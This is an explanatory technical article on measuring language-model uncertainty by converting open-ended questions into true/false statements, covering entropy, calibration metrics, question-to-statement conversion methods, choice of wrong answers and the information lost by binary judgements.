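# Converting open-ended questions into true/false statements to measure language model uncertainty

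## Why uncertainty scores from different question formats cannot be compared directly

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and researchers use these probabilities to measure how uncertain the model is about an answer. Scores from different question formats cannot be compared directly because the probabilities cover different sets of answers, such as four letters in a multiple-choice exam or any string of text when the model writes its own answer. Converting open-ended questions into true/false statements gives every question the same two outcomes. The conversion joins the question to one candidate answer and asks the model whether the result is true or false.

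Users cannot tell from accuracy alone which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models can both be right 90% of the time while only one has low confidence in its wrong answers. They reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no measure of whether confidence tracks correctness.

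### From token probabilities to an uncertainty score

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model spreads a total probability of one over every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole string, made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ and following a question q, is the product of the steps:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n \mid q) = p(w_1 \mid q) \cdot p(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \cdots p(w_n \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

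Suppose we ask a model who the first president of the United States was, and it gives a probability of 0.6 to "George" and then 0.95 to "Washington". The probability of the full answer is the product, 0.57. Longer answers multiply more numbers below one, so many researchers correct for length by taking the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens. With this correction, the same answer from the same model has a confidence of about 0.75 instead of 0.57.

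Two summaries of a distribution recur throughout this field. Top-answer probability is simply the probability of the likeliest answer. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero bits when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ K for K answers, when all are equally likely. It is summed over a set of responses called the output space. In *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) use only the option letters for multiple-choice questions, rescale their probabilities to sum to one and compute the entropy.

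The size of the output space then leaks into the score:

| Output space | Maximum entropy | Top-answer probability when guessing | Entropy if the top answer has 0.9 and the others share the rest equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or False | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| Four letters | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.63 bits |
| Ten letters | 3.32 bits | 0.10 | 0.79 bits |
| Any string | no fixed maximum | no fixed floor | depends on how many strings share the rest |

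An entropy of 0.9 bits means the top answer has a probability of about 0.68 when there are two options, but about 0.88 when there are ten and the other nine share the remainder evenly. A researcher who ranked tasks by raw entropy would call these two cases equally uncertain. MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam-style benchmark, has questions with ten options, so *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports normalised entropy when it compares datasets, although normalisation has its own problems.

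The entropy of a free answer has no fixed maximum to divide by. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token can add up to 17 bits, and the answer can be any length. In practice, researchers also change the measure when they change the format. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, gave models the same 421 general-knowledge questions with and without answer options. They could use the entropy of the option letters in the first case, but used the probability of the generated sequence and averages over its tokens in the second. Because some models kept writing past the answer, they had to ask for it in braces and also compute the scores on the part before the closing brace. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) removes the options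 from multiple-choice benchmarks and replaces the measures with rough counterparts. It leaves out one benchmark because many of its questions make no sense without their options.

### One answer, several wordings

A language model assigns separate probabilities to "Washington" and "George Washington", even when a person would treat them as the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of one idea share a fixed supply of probability, so each wording looks less likely than the idea itself. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water and offers "whirlpool bath" among the options. The model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list. In another example, GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada"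 when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

Their remedy divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, so that an option isn't penalized for rare wording. This raised accuracy on most of their datasets. But Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the quotients can exceed one, so they do not form a probability distribution. They can be used to rank options, but they can't be read directly as confidence scores.

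Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked how often competition between wordings can change which option wins. They add up the probability on all listed options. The remainder is the most probability that unlisted wordings could add to any option, so if it is smaller than the gap between the top two options, it cannot change the winner. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would only reach 0.45. If the two options had 0.30 and 0.25, the remaining 0.45 could change the winner. Showing the options in the prompt with letters, plus one worked example, moved nearly all the probability onto the options for every model they tried. This did not always improve accuracy. Two of the six models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate in the format that put the least probability on the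 listed options.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) replaced only the correct option on a school science test with its highest-scoring paraphrase. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 14 points for larger models on a harder version of the test. The method itself causes part of that rise, since picking the best of several wordings for one option can only help that option, but the size of the rise is still striking. They found similar sensitivity in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

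The 2023 reply is less reassuring about uncertainty than about accuracy. In the bathtub example, the top answer stays the same wherever the leftover 0.10 belongs, but the confidence in it could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65. Similarly, a model that splits its probability evenly between "Washington" and "George Washington" has one bit of entropy over strings but none over which president they name. One solution is to sample many answers and group those that mean the same before computing the entropy, which researchers call semantic entropy. Another is to stop measuring uncertainty over answers.

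### The same question as a true/false judgement

There are two common ways to turn a question and a candidate answer, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" and "George Washington", into a judgement.

A verification statement merges a question and its answer into one claim, such as "George Washington was the first president of the United States." *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts the claim into a fixed prompt that tells the model to say whether it is true or false, then reads the model's probabilities for the next token.

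The proposed-answer format does not require rewriting the question or the answer, so the answer can be a long piece of computer code or just a name. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) print the question, then a proposed answer, such as George Washington, then ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. They wanted this format because their models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with visible options. They did not expect the same without visible options, because the probability would be split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

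In both formats, the candidate's wording is in the input instead of the output, so different wordings no longer split the probability that the researcher measures, although a model may still respond differently to two wordings of one candidate. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes handling longer texts by splitting them into small claims and treating each as its own question with the labels True and False. The number of labels matters as much here as it did for letters. Moore, Roberts and Watson suggested adding a third label, "neutral", which they had not yet tried. The maximum entropy would then be 1.58 bits, so the scores would not be directly comparable with those from a two-label judgement.

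"True" has several forms of its own, such as "true", "TRUE" and versions with a leading space. Unlike the synonyms of an ordinary answer, these make a short list that a researcher can write down in full. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses five forms of each word and keeps those that the model encodes as a single token. Let 𝒯 be the set of True tokens and ℱ the set of False tokens, and let p(v) be the probability of token v right after the prompt. Then

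$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} p(v) + \sum_{v \in \mathcal{F}} p(v)}$$

The lettered version replaces the two words with the labels (A) and (B). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) computes the same quantity from the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. If the True forms have a total probability of 0.60, the False forms 0.20, and other tokens the remaining 0.20, the unscaled value is 0.60 and P(True) is 0.75.

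Binary entropy, the entropy of this two-way split, is then 0.81 bits out of a possible 1. It measures how uncertain the model is about its judgement, not whether it accepts the candidate. A P(True) of 0.02 gives only 0.14 bits because the model firmly rejects the candidate. P(True) is therefore the number to use when deciding whether to trust an answer.

### Where the candidate answer comes from

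A researcher can put the reference answer, which the dataset records as correct, in the statement. P(True) then measures whether the model recognises a correct answer. This test is weak on its own, because a model that answers True to every statement would pass it. Such a model has answer bias, which is a tendency to favour one label regardless of the statement's content.

Using a wrong answer, such as Barack Obama for the first US president, tests whether the model rejects a false statement. The difficulty depends on which wrong answer is chosen, and John Adams would be harder to reject than Obama. Kadavath and colleagues used both the correct option and one random incorrect option for each question, which doubles the number of items and fixes the base rate, the share of statements that are true, at one half.

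When a model is in use, no reference answer is available, so the model judges its own answer. It first answers the question, then judges that answer, and P(True) serves as its confidence. The base rate of true statements is then the model's accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues expected this task to be harder than judging human-written options, since a model's own answers may lie close to the line between what it would accept and what it would reject. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) for typical samples was near 50%.

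*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model sees the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and is then asked for its confidence. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. P(True) for a model's own answer therefore depends on both the model's assessment of the answer and who seems to have given it, so it will not necessarily match the score for the same answer in a user's message.

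### Calibration and the other yardsticks

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the judged answers are right. If ten candidate answers each get a P(True) of 0.8, eight of them should be correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gap between confidence and accuracy in one number. The researcher sorts judgements into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a model makes ten judgements at 0.9 confidence and gets seven right, and ten at 0.6 and gets six right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while other groups use bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

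The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A confidence of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance of winning a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged but make well-calibrated scores badly calibrated.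 A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

Even rescaling the probability of True against False changes all of these measures. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compared the unscaled probability of True with the rescaled version on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Rescaling cut the mean ECE from 0.34 to 0.21 and raised the mean AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69. This makes sense because a low unscaled value can mean either that the model favours False or that its probability went to some other token. The mean Brier score also improved, from 0.38 to 0.27. The rescaled scores ranked true statements above false ones fairly often, but as probabilities they were still less accurate than a constant answer of 0.5, which would have a Brier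 score of 0.25.

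## Turning a question and an answer into a true/false statement

Most datasets contain questions and answers, which must be combined into verification statements. People do this easily, but automatic converters make mistakes, some of which leave a statement with the wrong label.

In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) built the first system that automatically converts whole question-answering datasets. They wanted training material for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports another. Reading-comprehension questions come with a passage, so once a question and its answer form a sentence, a model can judge whether the passage supports that sentence. They produced more than 500,000 passage-sentence pairs from five datasets. Tests of P(True) often leave out the passage, so the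 model must judge the sentence from what it learned in training.

### The steps

One of their examples is the question "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's", an American supermarket chain. The conversion goes as follows:

1. Choose a candidate answer. Trader Joe's is the reference answer. For a false statement we need a wrong one, such as Walmart.
2. Replace the question word. The answer takes over from "where", but in a different place. "Where" belongs with "go" and not with "buy", so the answer has to follow "go".
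3. Repair the word order. "Does" disappears and "go" becomes "goes".
4. Add prepositions and articles. Here the answer needs "to" in front of it.
5. Assign the label, which is True for the reference answer.
6. Check the result, "Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries."

The statement is then ready for a true/false prompt, such as the lettered one that Srey and colleagues used.

### Rules, crowdworkers and a neural converter

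Demszky and colleagues first wrote these steps as rules. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, finds the question word, the main verb, and any helping verb or stray prepositions, and the rules rearrange them. About 10% of the system's mistakes came from the parser. For example, a parser may mistake the verb "end" for a noun in "When did the war end?" Other mistakes came from choices that native speakers make without thinking. We say "Sam works at WHO" but "Sam works at the UN", and no simple rule determines when an organisation's name needs "the".

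The team then paid crowdworkers to write statements. Some corrected the rules' output and others wrote from scratch. The team didn't show them the passage, because they might have added facts from it that were in neither the question nor the answer. In samples of 100, 97% of the corrected statements were valid, compared with 91% of those written from scratch. But the corrected statements could be biased towards the rules' phrasing, so the team used only statements written from scratch for testing.

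A neural network trained on the resulting 100,000 or so examples reads a question and an answer and writes the statement word by word. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation, its output matched a human-written statement exactly 45–57% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the rule-based system did so 30–54% of the time. Exact matching understates the quality of both systems because most questions have more than one good conversion. Crowdworkers rating grammar from 1 to 5 gave the neural statements 3.9, the rule-based ones 3.8 and the human ones 4.6. Both systems did best on "who" questions, where the answer often just replaces "who", and worst on "which" questions, where the system has to keep the right amount of a phrase like "which corporate sponsor".

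Some conversion errors do more harm than others. The rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", which is ungrammatical but still clear. The neural converter got that one right, but it turned "When did Johnson crash into the wall?" into a statement that Johnson *shot* into the wall halfway through the race. That statement is fluent but makes a different claim, and it is still labeled True. This kind of error is worse for measuring uncertainty, because a model that correctly rejects the statement is marked wrong.

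Pîrtoacă, Rebedea and Rușeți (2018), in *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models*, used about 150 handwritten rules for 36 types of question. The rules turn a question into a template with a gap, such as "FIFA stands for ___", and fill the gap with each candidate answer. The true and false versions therefore differ only in the candidate, but they also share any fault in the template. For example, "Which ocean does Portugal border?" became "___ (ocean) Portugal border". The damage was probably limited, because they only needed to rank four candidates against each other and all four had the same broken grammar. The risk is greater for a researcher who wants to read P(True) as a probability, since clumsy wording could lower the score of every statement from that template.

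One remedy is to remove the bad sentences by hand. *DART* (Zhang, Radev and colleagues, 2020) applied the rules of Demszky and colleagues to questions about Wikipedia tables, then screened the output this way, which left 4,204 sentences. For example, a question that began "In which year" became "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in 2004".

### A wrong answer does not always make a false statement

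Suppose a passage says that Jim drove to Trader Joe's for groceries. The passage neither supports nor contradicts the statement "Jim goes to Walmart to buy groceries", since Jim might use both shops. Demszky and colleagues warn that a wrong answer doesn't always give a contradiction, so they label statements from wrong answers "not entailed", which covers both contradicted and unsupported claims.

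To check this, crowdworkers read film plot summaries and rated how likely each of 2,000 statements about the plots was to be true. Half the statements came from correct answers and half from wrong ones. The crowdworkers rated more than 90% of the statements from correct answers as more likely true than false. They rated about 80% of those from wrong answers as not likely to be true, so a reader could reasonably accept about a fifth of them.

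A true/false test has no label for "unsupported". Marking every statement built from a wrong answer as False assumes that each question has only one right answer, but many have several. If the film result carried over, a balanced set of 100 statements would have around ten doubtful labels among its 50 false ones. A model that reasonably answered True to those ten statements would look confidently wrong. The share of doubtful labels is probably lower for questions with a single factual answer, such as a date of birth.

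Conversion can also turn a wrong answer into a true statement. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) gives the example of the question "How old is the vice president of the United States?" with the wrong answer "Mike Pence". The paper's converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which was true during Pence's term but doesn't give an age. This happens when the answer is the wrong type, so it's worth checking that the answer to a "how old" question is a number.

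### Conversion by language models

Chen and colleagues trained T5, a pretrained language model, on the crowdworkers' statements. It could convert questions that the rules could not, such as "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", where the answer has to go at the end. One of its typical mistakes was to copy a long question and leave out the answer. For example, it turned a question asking for another name for Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party into a statement about how Roosevelt formed the party, without the other name. Such a statement gets the same P(True) whichever candidate answer is being tested.

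These failures were uncommon. Chen and colleagues examined 300 errors by the model that checked the converted statements against a passage, and traced only seven to the conversion. When they instead added the answer to the end of the question, the checking model did worse on all the datasets. But that model was trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, so this result is weaker evidence about current models, which can read a question with a proposed answer beside it.

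*Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) reports the same problem of missing answers, regardless of the converter's size. As a crude fix, a program added the answer to the end of any statement that contained fewer than half of the answer's tokens. Some statements then repeated the answer, but this was better than omitting it.

A general-purpose language model needs only an instruction to do this conversion. The prompt in *CoverBench* (2024) asks the model to turn a question and answer "into a declarative form" and gives one example. The question is "What is the population of Europe? Round to the nearest million", the answer is 741,000,000, and the statement is "The population of Europe, rounded to the nearest million, is 741,000,000." The example shows the model that the rounding instruction is part of the claim. Without the mention of rounding, the statement would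 strictly be false, since the population is almost never a whole number of millions.

With such models, the content of the statement is harder to control than its grammar. In *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a graduate-level benchmark in materials science, starting with 1,757 questions drawn from research articles, each with an answer of about 150 words. They had GPT-4o turn each pair into a question with a yes or no answer. The first attempts had three faults. Many items included so much detail that they gave away the answer. The model was strongly biased toward items whose answer was True. The items were also too simple, and few required a comparison or an approximate value.

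The team then chose each label first and asked GPT-4o to write an item to fit it, which produced 878 true items and 879 false ones. Because the split is nearly even, a bias toward answering "true" or "false" can't by itself get a model more than about half the items right. The team also told GPT-4o to leave out details that added no difficulty, and to write "around" or "more than" where an exact figure didn't matter.

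With long answers, though, the conversion changes what the question tests. One original question is about the structural changes in clusters of a fluorescent compound as the liquid around them shrinks to less than a micrometre. The answer describes two changes and the reasons for them. The converted question is only whether the clusters become denser because of enhanced solubility, and the answer is yes. A model could judge that claim correctly without being able to describe the process, so P(True) for the converted question does not measure the model's confidence in the full answer.

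Cheung and colleagues had two doctoral students check a sample of 50 question-answer pairs, and about 93% of the answers were correct, relevant and coherent. The check did not cover the yes/no items made from these long answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73% on the yes/no items, the highest of three commercial models from early 2025. Llasmol, a chemistry model, scored 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring looked for the word YES or NO in the output, and Cheung and colleagues think specialised training made the model less able to answer this way. Rescaled P(True) would hide this problem because it gives a number between 0 and 1 even when both words are very unlikely.

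### Choosing the wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests are the simplest source of wrong answers because they already include them. For other questions, Pîrtoacă and colleagues use the correct answer to a different question about the same passage as a wrong answer. For example, one passage has questions about which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50 and which represented the NFC, the two halves of the National Football League. Each answer is a plausible wrong answer to the other question.

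In *FaVIQ*, Park, Min and colleagues (2021) built 188,000 claims in two ways. For ordinary questions, they used the mistakes of a question-answering system. The system's highest-scoring answer that differed from the reference was often valid too, so they filtered the candidates. For ambiguous questions, they swapped the answers to two readings. For example, a question about when a film was made could mean the year of filming, 2000, or the year of release, 2001. Swapping the answers gives the false claim that filming took place in 2001. People are likely to make these mix-ups because the ambiguous questions came from real users.

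Another method changes one relation in a true statement. The instructions in *Programming with Data* (2026) replace "increase" with "decrease" to make "The diaphragm contracts to increase thoracic volume" false. They also let the researcher set the percentage of true items. *NUMINA* (2025) negates the statement, so "Bob sits next to Alice" becomes "Bob does not sit next to Alice". Negation is easy and usually makes a true statement false. But if "not" appears mostly in false statements, a model can learn to say False whenever it sees the word.

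Park and colleagues measured how large this problem can be by training a model to label claims without showing it any evidence. The model scored 79% on FEVER, an older dataset whose false claims came from crowdworkers editing sentences. The word pairs most typical of false claims there included "is not" and "only a". The model scored 51% on the claims from ambiguous questions, about the same as guessing, and 59% on those built from the system's mistakes, so even these contained some clues. The test works best with a model that knows little about the world. A large language model can judge many claims from memory, so a high score without evidence wouldn't show that the wording contained clues.

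Easy wrong answers cause trouble even without such clues. Suppose a model has only a vague idea of who played in Super Bowl 50:

| Candidate for the AFC team | Label | P(True) | Binary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Broncos | True | 0.60 | 0.97 bits |
| Manchester United | False | 0.02 | 0.14 bits |
| Carolina Panthers | False | 0.55 | 0.99 bits |

If the test pairs the Broncos with Manchester United, an English soccer club, the model classifies both statements correctly at a cutoff of 0.5, with an average entropy of 0.56 bits and a Brier score of 0.08. If the test uses the Panthers instead, the model classifies one of the two correctly, with an average entropy of 0.98 bits and a Brier score of 0.23. The model is the same in both tests, but it looks fairly certain in the first because half of the score comes from a statement that is easy to reject, since a soccer club doesn't play American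 football.

This would also distort comparisons between tasks. If a history test has silly wrong answers and a chemistry test has subtle ones, a model will seem more certain about history even if it would answer open-ended questions equally well in both subjects.

The accuracy results in *FaVIQ* support the same conclusion. The best system correctly judged about 75% of the claims built from another system's mistakes, but only 65% of those built from ambiguous questions. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets contain different questions and the second had far fewer training examples. Still, a ten-point gap between sets built from similar sources is a good reason to report how the wrong answers were made.

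Many researchers now ask for difficult wrong answers. The instructions for *SuperGPQA* (2025), a graduate-level exam benchmark, call for incorrect statements that are "somewhat misleading" and free of obvious errors. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), the model writes its own alternatives to an answer and then rates each one separately. The average P(True) of these alternatives was high, which suggests that many of them were plausible to the model. A researcher could also use P(True) to remove wrong answers that are too easy to spot, though using a different model from the one being tested would be fairer.

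Harder wrong answers make it more likely that the label is wrong or that people can't agree on it. Three native English speakers with access to search engines checked 300 claims from *FaVIQ*. They agreed with the label on 97% of the claims from ordinary questions and 93% of those from ambiguous ones.

### Three conversions by hand

The question "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" has the reference answer "Denver Broncos". This name replaces the whole phrase "which NFL team", because anyone who knows the Broncos knows they are an NFL team. The word order can stay the same because that phrase is already the subject. Adding an article gives "The Denver Broncos represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50", which is true. For the false version, we replace the Broncos with the Carolina Panthers, who represented the NFC.

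The number comes from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, who use it as an example in their instructions. A small open economy has income Y = 1000, consumption C = 700, government spending G = 150 and investment I = 250 − 1000r, and the world interest rate r is 5%. The question asks for net exports, with the options 50, −50, 150 and −150. Investment is 250 − 50 = 200, so

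$$NX = Y - C - I - G = 1000 - 700 - 200 - 150 = -50$$

The statement has to repeat every condition in the question: "In a small open economy with Y = 1000, C = 700, G = 150 and I = 250 − 1000r, net exports are −50 if the world interest rate is 5%." Without the interest rate, nobody could tell whether the statement was true. The wrong options are well chosen, since reversing the sign gives 50 and forgetting investment gives 150. A false statement that gave net exports as 7,000 would test much less.

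The third item is from Pîrtoacă and colleagues: "Which of the following has been discovered first?", with the options car, phone, airplane and wireless communication. If the correct answer is phone, the usual steps give "The phone has been discovered first", which is neither true nor false until we know what the phone is being compared with. Putting the options back gives "Of the car, the phone, the airplane and wireless communication, the phone came first." This can be true or false, but the model still has to compare all four inventions to judge it, so most researchers would drop the item.

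### Screening and checking

Several groups look for such items before converting anything. The filter in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) rejects questions that contain "which of the following", "EXCEPT" or "all of the above", or that ask which option "best describes" something. This catches the phone question, but it would also reject another item from Pîrtoacă and colleagues, which asks which of the following materials makes up most of Earth's core, even though that item converts well to "Earth's core is mainly made of iron".

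Liu and colleagues use a finer rule for true/false items. The question and its correct option must form a statement that is definitely true or false. But they wanted each question in four formats (multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended), so they kept only questions that suited all four. Four language models voted on each question, and at least three had to approve. Of 80,694 questions from six exam benchmarks, 30,669 passed, and 11,842 (about 15% of the original set) were left after rewriting and review. Results on such a set apply to questions that convert well, which may be easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark.

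For the questions that passed, one model wrote each new version and two others reviewed it. If the reviewers disagreed, the fourth model decided. The checklist for true/false items has eight points:

1. The question and answer fields both have content.
2. The item really is a true/false item.
3. The answer is in a valid true/false form.
4. The wording is grammatical, clear and understandable without further context.
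5. The label is correct.
6. Only one label is defensible.
7. The statement keeps the meaning of the original, with no conditions added or removed.
8. Numbers, names, formulas and technical terms are intact, and phrases such as "which of the following" are gone.

Points 5 to 7 would catch the worst errors, including the crash that became a shot and the vice president's missing age. The reviewers are language models, though, and can make the same factual mistakes as the writer. Liu and colleagues therefore asked three people to check a sample from all four formats. On average, they judged that the meaning had survived in 98% of their ratings and that the answer still fitted the question in 92%. All three agreed that the answer fitted for only 81% of the items. Even after two rounds of automatic review, the remaining problems with answers, in about 8% of ratings, are enough to affect a calibration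 score.

Liu and colleagues then trained models on the converted questions. They wrote three versions of each question in each format and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two of the three right. These are the results for GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Training | True/false items solved | Questions solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 12.1% |
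| Every question in four formats | 77.5% | 19.6% |
| A random 30% of questions in four formats, the rest multiple choice | 73.9% | 17.0% |
| Multiple choice only, same amount of training as the row above | 63.5% | 12.1% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same amount of training and differ only in format. More multiple-choice training barely helped with true/false items, while training in several formats raised the score by more than 11 points over the untrained model. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, and the share of questions it solved in all four formats rose from 6.7% to 13.4% after full training.

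The improvement on true/false items did not carry over to other tests. Full training raised true/false accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that Liu and colleagues had not rewritten. The model trained on multiple choice alone scored 62.6%. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the model getting used to how these particular statements are written. The study also measured accuracy but not confidence, so a model trained this way could judge more statements correctly and still have a badly calibrated P(True).

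## What a true/false judgement keeps and loses, in theory

Even a perfect conversion loses information. A true/false judgement shows how much probability a model gives to one candidate answer, but not how the model spreads the rest over other answers. We can calculate the loss exactly if each question has only one right answer. Questions with several right answers need separate treatment.

### The exact loss

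In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon (1948) required that a measure of uncertainty give the same total when we break one choice into two steps. His example has three outcomes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We can first choose between the first outcome and "one of the others", which is a fifty-fifty choice. Half the time we then have to choose between the other two, which now have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. So

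$$H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac16\right) = H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 H\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13\right) = 1 + 0.46 = 1.46 \text{ bits}$$

Shannon proved that entropy is the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, that meets this requirement and two milder ones. The milder requirements are that the measure changes smoothly with the probabilities and grows with the number of equally likely outcomes.

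A true/false statement is the first step of such a split. Let p₁ be the candidate's probability and h(p₁) its binary entropy. Each rival answer i has a probability pᵢ, which is a share qᵢ of the remaining 1 − p₁. Substituting pᵢ = (1 − p₁)qᵢ into the entropy formula gives

$$H(p) = -p_1 \log_2 p_1 - \sum_{i \ge 2} (1-p_1)\,q_i\,\big[\log_2(1-p_1) + \log_2 q_i\big]$$

The shares qᵢ add up to one, so this simplifies to

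$$H(p) = h(p_1) + (1-p_1)\,H(q)$$

The judgement keeps the first term and loses the second, which is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we learned whether the candidate was right. None would remain if it was right, but if it was wrong, which has probability 1 − p₁, we still wouldn't know which of the other answers was right.

| Distribution | Entropy before conversion | Entropy after | Lost |
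|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate at 0.5, one rival at 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| Candidate at 0.5, nine rivals sharing 0.5 equally | 2.58 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Candidate at 0.7, thirty rivals sharing 0.3 equally | 2.35 bits | 0.88 bits | 1.47 bits |

The first two cases look identical after conversion, although the first has one alternative answer and the second has nine. The third case has more entropy than the first before conversion but less after it. Either ranking can be right, depending on what we want to know. If we only want to know whether to trust the candidate, the third case is better, because the candidate is right 70% of the time instead of 50%. If the candidate is wrong and we have to find the right answer, the first case is much easier because only one alternative remains, as when a doctor rules out one of two possible diagnoses.

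With K possible answers, the loss is at most (1 − p₁) log₂(K − 1). For a candidate with probability 0.9, this limit is 0.16 bits with four options and 0.32 bits with ten. Conversion therefore loses little when the model is nearly sure of the candidate, and it most obscures the differences between questions when the model is least sure. Free answers have no fixed K, so the loss has no fixed limit.

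Converting a question to a true/false judgement can lose most of the original entropy. MacKay (2003), in the textbook chapter *Probability, Entropy, and Inference*, lists how often each of 27 characters (the letters and the space) occurs in an English computer manual. The entropy of a randomly chosen character is about 4.11 bits. The space is the most likely character, with a probability of 0.1928, so the statement "this character is a space" has a binary entropy of only about 0.71 bits. The true/false score therefore leaves out more than 80% of the original uncertainty.

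When a question is open-ended, even a model's best answer often has a probability below one half. In that range, binary entropy falls as the model becomes less sure of the answer, which is another reason to use P(True) itself when deciding whether to trust an answer.

### Judging every candidate

A researcher can recover the lost term by having the model judge the rival answers too, for example in sequence. In Shannon's example, the model would first assign the first answer a probability of 1/2. It would then assign the second answer 2/3, on the assumption that the first is wrong. If both are wrong, the third is certain. The two judgements have entropies of 1 and 0.92 bits, and we need the second only half the time, so the total is again 1.46 bits. This follows from the chain rule for entropy, which also works for longer lists.

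Judging the candidates in sequence, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are wrong, always gives probabilities that sum to 1. With three candidates, if the first gets 1/3 and the second is judged 1/2 likely once the first is ruled out, the second gets half of the remaining 2/3, or 1/3, and the third gets what is left. The order of the candidates would not change an ideal reasoner's distribution, but it may change a real model's. Later prompts also have to tell the model to rule out the earlier candidates, which is an unusual request when one of them may be correct.

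A simpler method is to judge each candidate in its own prompt. If the resulting values of P(True) match the original probabilities, they contain the whole distribution, and we can compute its entropy from them. Adding up the binary entropies of the judgements instead gives too large a value. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, but the four judgements have 0.81 bits each, which add up to 3.25. The judgements depend on each other, because if one candidate is right, the other three are wrong. Shannon showed that entropies add up only for independent events, and that otherwise the joint entropy is smaller than the sum.

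### Why separate judgements need rescaling

Separate prompts don't force the judgements to add up to one. Suppose a model gives four candidates a P(True) of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The total is 1.8, which is impossible for a set of answers of which exactly one is right. To compute an entropy over the four answers, we have to turn these numbers into a distribution, and there is more than one way to do it:

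| Candidate | Separate P(True) | Divided by the total | Rescaled through the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | – | 1.71 bits | 1.27 bits |

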